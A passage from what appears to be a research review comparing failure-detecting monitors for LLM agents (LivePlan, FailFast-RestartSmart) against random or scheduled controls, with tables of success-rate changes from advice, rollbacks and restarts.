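| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
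| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

The periodic adviser achieved 57% of LivePlan's gain for DeepSeek-V3, 85% for Gemini and 37% for MiniMax. Its good advice at fixed times also helped at least as much as generic standard messages sent at times the monitor chose.

LivePlan's lead over the periodic adviser averages 3.7 points. The interval is about −0.9 to 8.3 assuming independent runs, and a comparison paired by task would probably narrow it. On tasks where two unassisted runs had the same outcome, the lead shrinks to 13 successes in 669 attempts, or 1.9 points. Some shrinkage is expected because this restriction excludes the tasks whose outcomes change most easily.

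LivePlan's lead over the periodic adviser comes from turning fewer successes into failures. Compared with the unassisted runs, the periodic adviser turned 99 failures into successes across the three agents, and LivePlan turned 92. But the periodic adviser also turned 44 successes into failures, while LivePlan did so only 11 times. That could mean the monitor was good at leaving successful runs alone.

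LivePlan's lead could also come from interrupting less. It called the adviser 2.3 times per task for DeepSeek-V3, 3.0 for Gemini and 1.5 for MiniMax, compared with 3.3, 7.4 and 7.4 for the periodic version. Removing the monitor also appears to have removed its blocking of actions and its hints to the adviser. A better control would keep the hints and the blocking where possible, and call the adviser as often as LivePlan does, but at random steps or on a slower schedule. Until someone runs that test, LivePlan's lead can't be credited to its timing.

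### A strong stopping monitor without a random-restart control

FailFast-RestartSmart, a restart system built by Wang and colleagues, has one of the clearer advantages over a schedule, but only for stopping runs. Their control scored each run by its step count alone, with the same tolerance for stopping successful runs. At a tolerance of 5%, the monitor caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures and saved 20.4% of its tokens, while the step count caught 19.8% and saved 11.4%. Random stopping at the monitor's rate would have caught about 13%. For the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, the monitor and the step count both caught 34.7% of failures, but the monitor acted earlier and saved 15.7% of tokens, compared with 10.9% for the step count.

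Some of the monitor's skill at catching failures may come from recognising hard tasks. A version that couldn't read the agent's recent steps still caught 22.8% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures. Recognising hard tasks is useful for saving tokens, but much less useful for restarts.

At the looser tolerance that produced the largest restart gain, the monitor flagged about 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Cold restarts turned about 23 of the failures into successes and about 22 of the successes into failures, a net gain of one run, or 0.2 points. Random cold restarts should make little difference on average, because a restarted run gets a fresh budget in this system. Using the monitor to choose which runs to cold restart therefore probably added almost nothing for this agent and setting. With other agents and settings, cold restarts gained between 0.6 and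 2.6 points.

The restarts that offered the agent its old edits gained 5.2 points, and here the random baseline is much harder to guess. Wang and colleagues report no group with random restarts, or with restarts triggered by step count. Among the flagged runs, these restarts rescued 28.9% of the failures and ruined 8.8% of the successes. If all runs responded in this way, restarting a random 38.8% of them would gain

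0.388 × (0.334 × 0.289 − 0.666 × 0.088) = 0.015

or 1.5 points. The true figure is probably higher. The same calculation for cold restarts gives a loss of 4.5 points, although the real effect should be near zero. It goes wrong because flagged runs tend to come from hard tasks, where restarts do badly, while random restarts would include more runs on easy tasks. Random restarts with saved edits might therefore achieve a large part of the 5.2 points, and the published results can't show how large.

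### Results by intervention and baseline success

The next table sorts the results by type of intervention. Changes are in percentage points from the unassisted agent.

| Intervention | Agent | Success alone | Uninformed control | Monitor or trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step by a stronger model | Llama 3B, harder tasks | 30% | +17.5 (random) | +32.5 |
| One step by a stronger model | Llama 3B, easier tasks | 35% | +15.0 (random) | +25.0 |
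| Advice from a stronger model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | +13.0 (schedule) | +15.2 |
| Advice from a stronger model | DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | +7.0 (schedule) | +12.3 |
| Advice from a stronger model | MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | +2.0 (schedule) | +5.5 |
| Forced kind of action | Qwen3-8B | score of roughly 42 | +0.8 (schedule) | +2.8 |
| Rollback | Qwen-3-8B | 57% | −8.0 (random) | −6.0 to −2.3 |
| Cold restart, fresh budget | Qwen3.6-27B | 67% | about 0 (estimated) | +0.2 |
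| Restart after 16 of 30 calls | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69% | −42.3 (schedule) | 0 (perfect alarm) |
| Restart after 16 of 30 calls | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | +2.3 (schedule) | +2.3 (perfect alarm) |

Uninformed interventions helped most when a stronger model supplied an action or advice and the agent usually failed on its own. This makes sense because such an agent has few successes to lose and the stronger model can supply knowledge the agent lacks. The unassisted agent is then an especially misleading baseline for a monitor, since even a useless monitor attached to Gemini could have shown a 13-point gain.

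When the same agent tries again, the result depends on the budget for the new attempt. Full resets in the guessing game and cold restarts of coding agents both came with a fresh budget, and random ones reduced performance little or not at all. Restarts that had to fit into the remaining calls severely reduced a slow agent's performance.

The table doesn't show whether differences in effect come from baseline success or from the type of intervention, because it was mostly the agents with low success rates that received help from stronger models. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. The same rollbacks that hurt Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA raised its success rate on ALFWorld from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 7.9%. Wang and colleagues also tested feedback from Claude Sonnet 4 on three coding agents. With the feedback, the weakest agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, the middle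 agent's barely changed (62.2% to 63.0%), and the strongest agent's fell from 66.6% to 63.4%.

The monitors' lead over their controls shows no such pattern. It was 15 points for Llama 3B on the harder tasks but only 2.3 points for Gemini, which had the lowest success rate in the table. The 15-point lead came from the policy trained on the effects of random help. On the same tasks, asking for help in states that looked likely to lead to failure scored about 5 points lower than random help.
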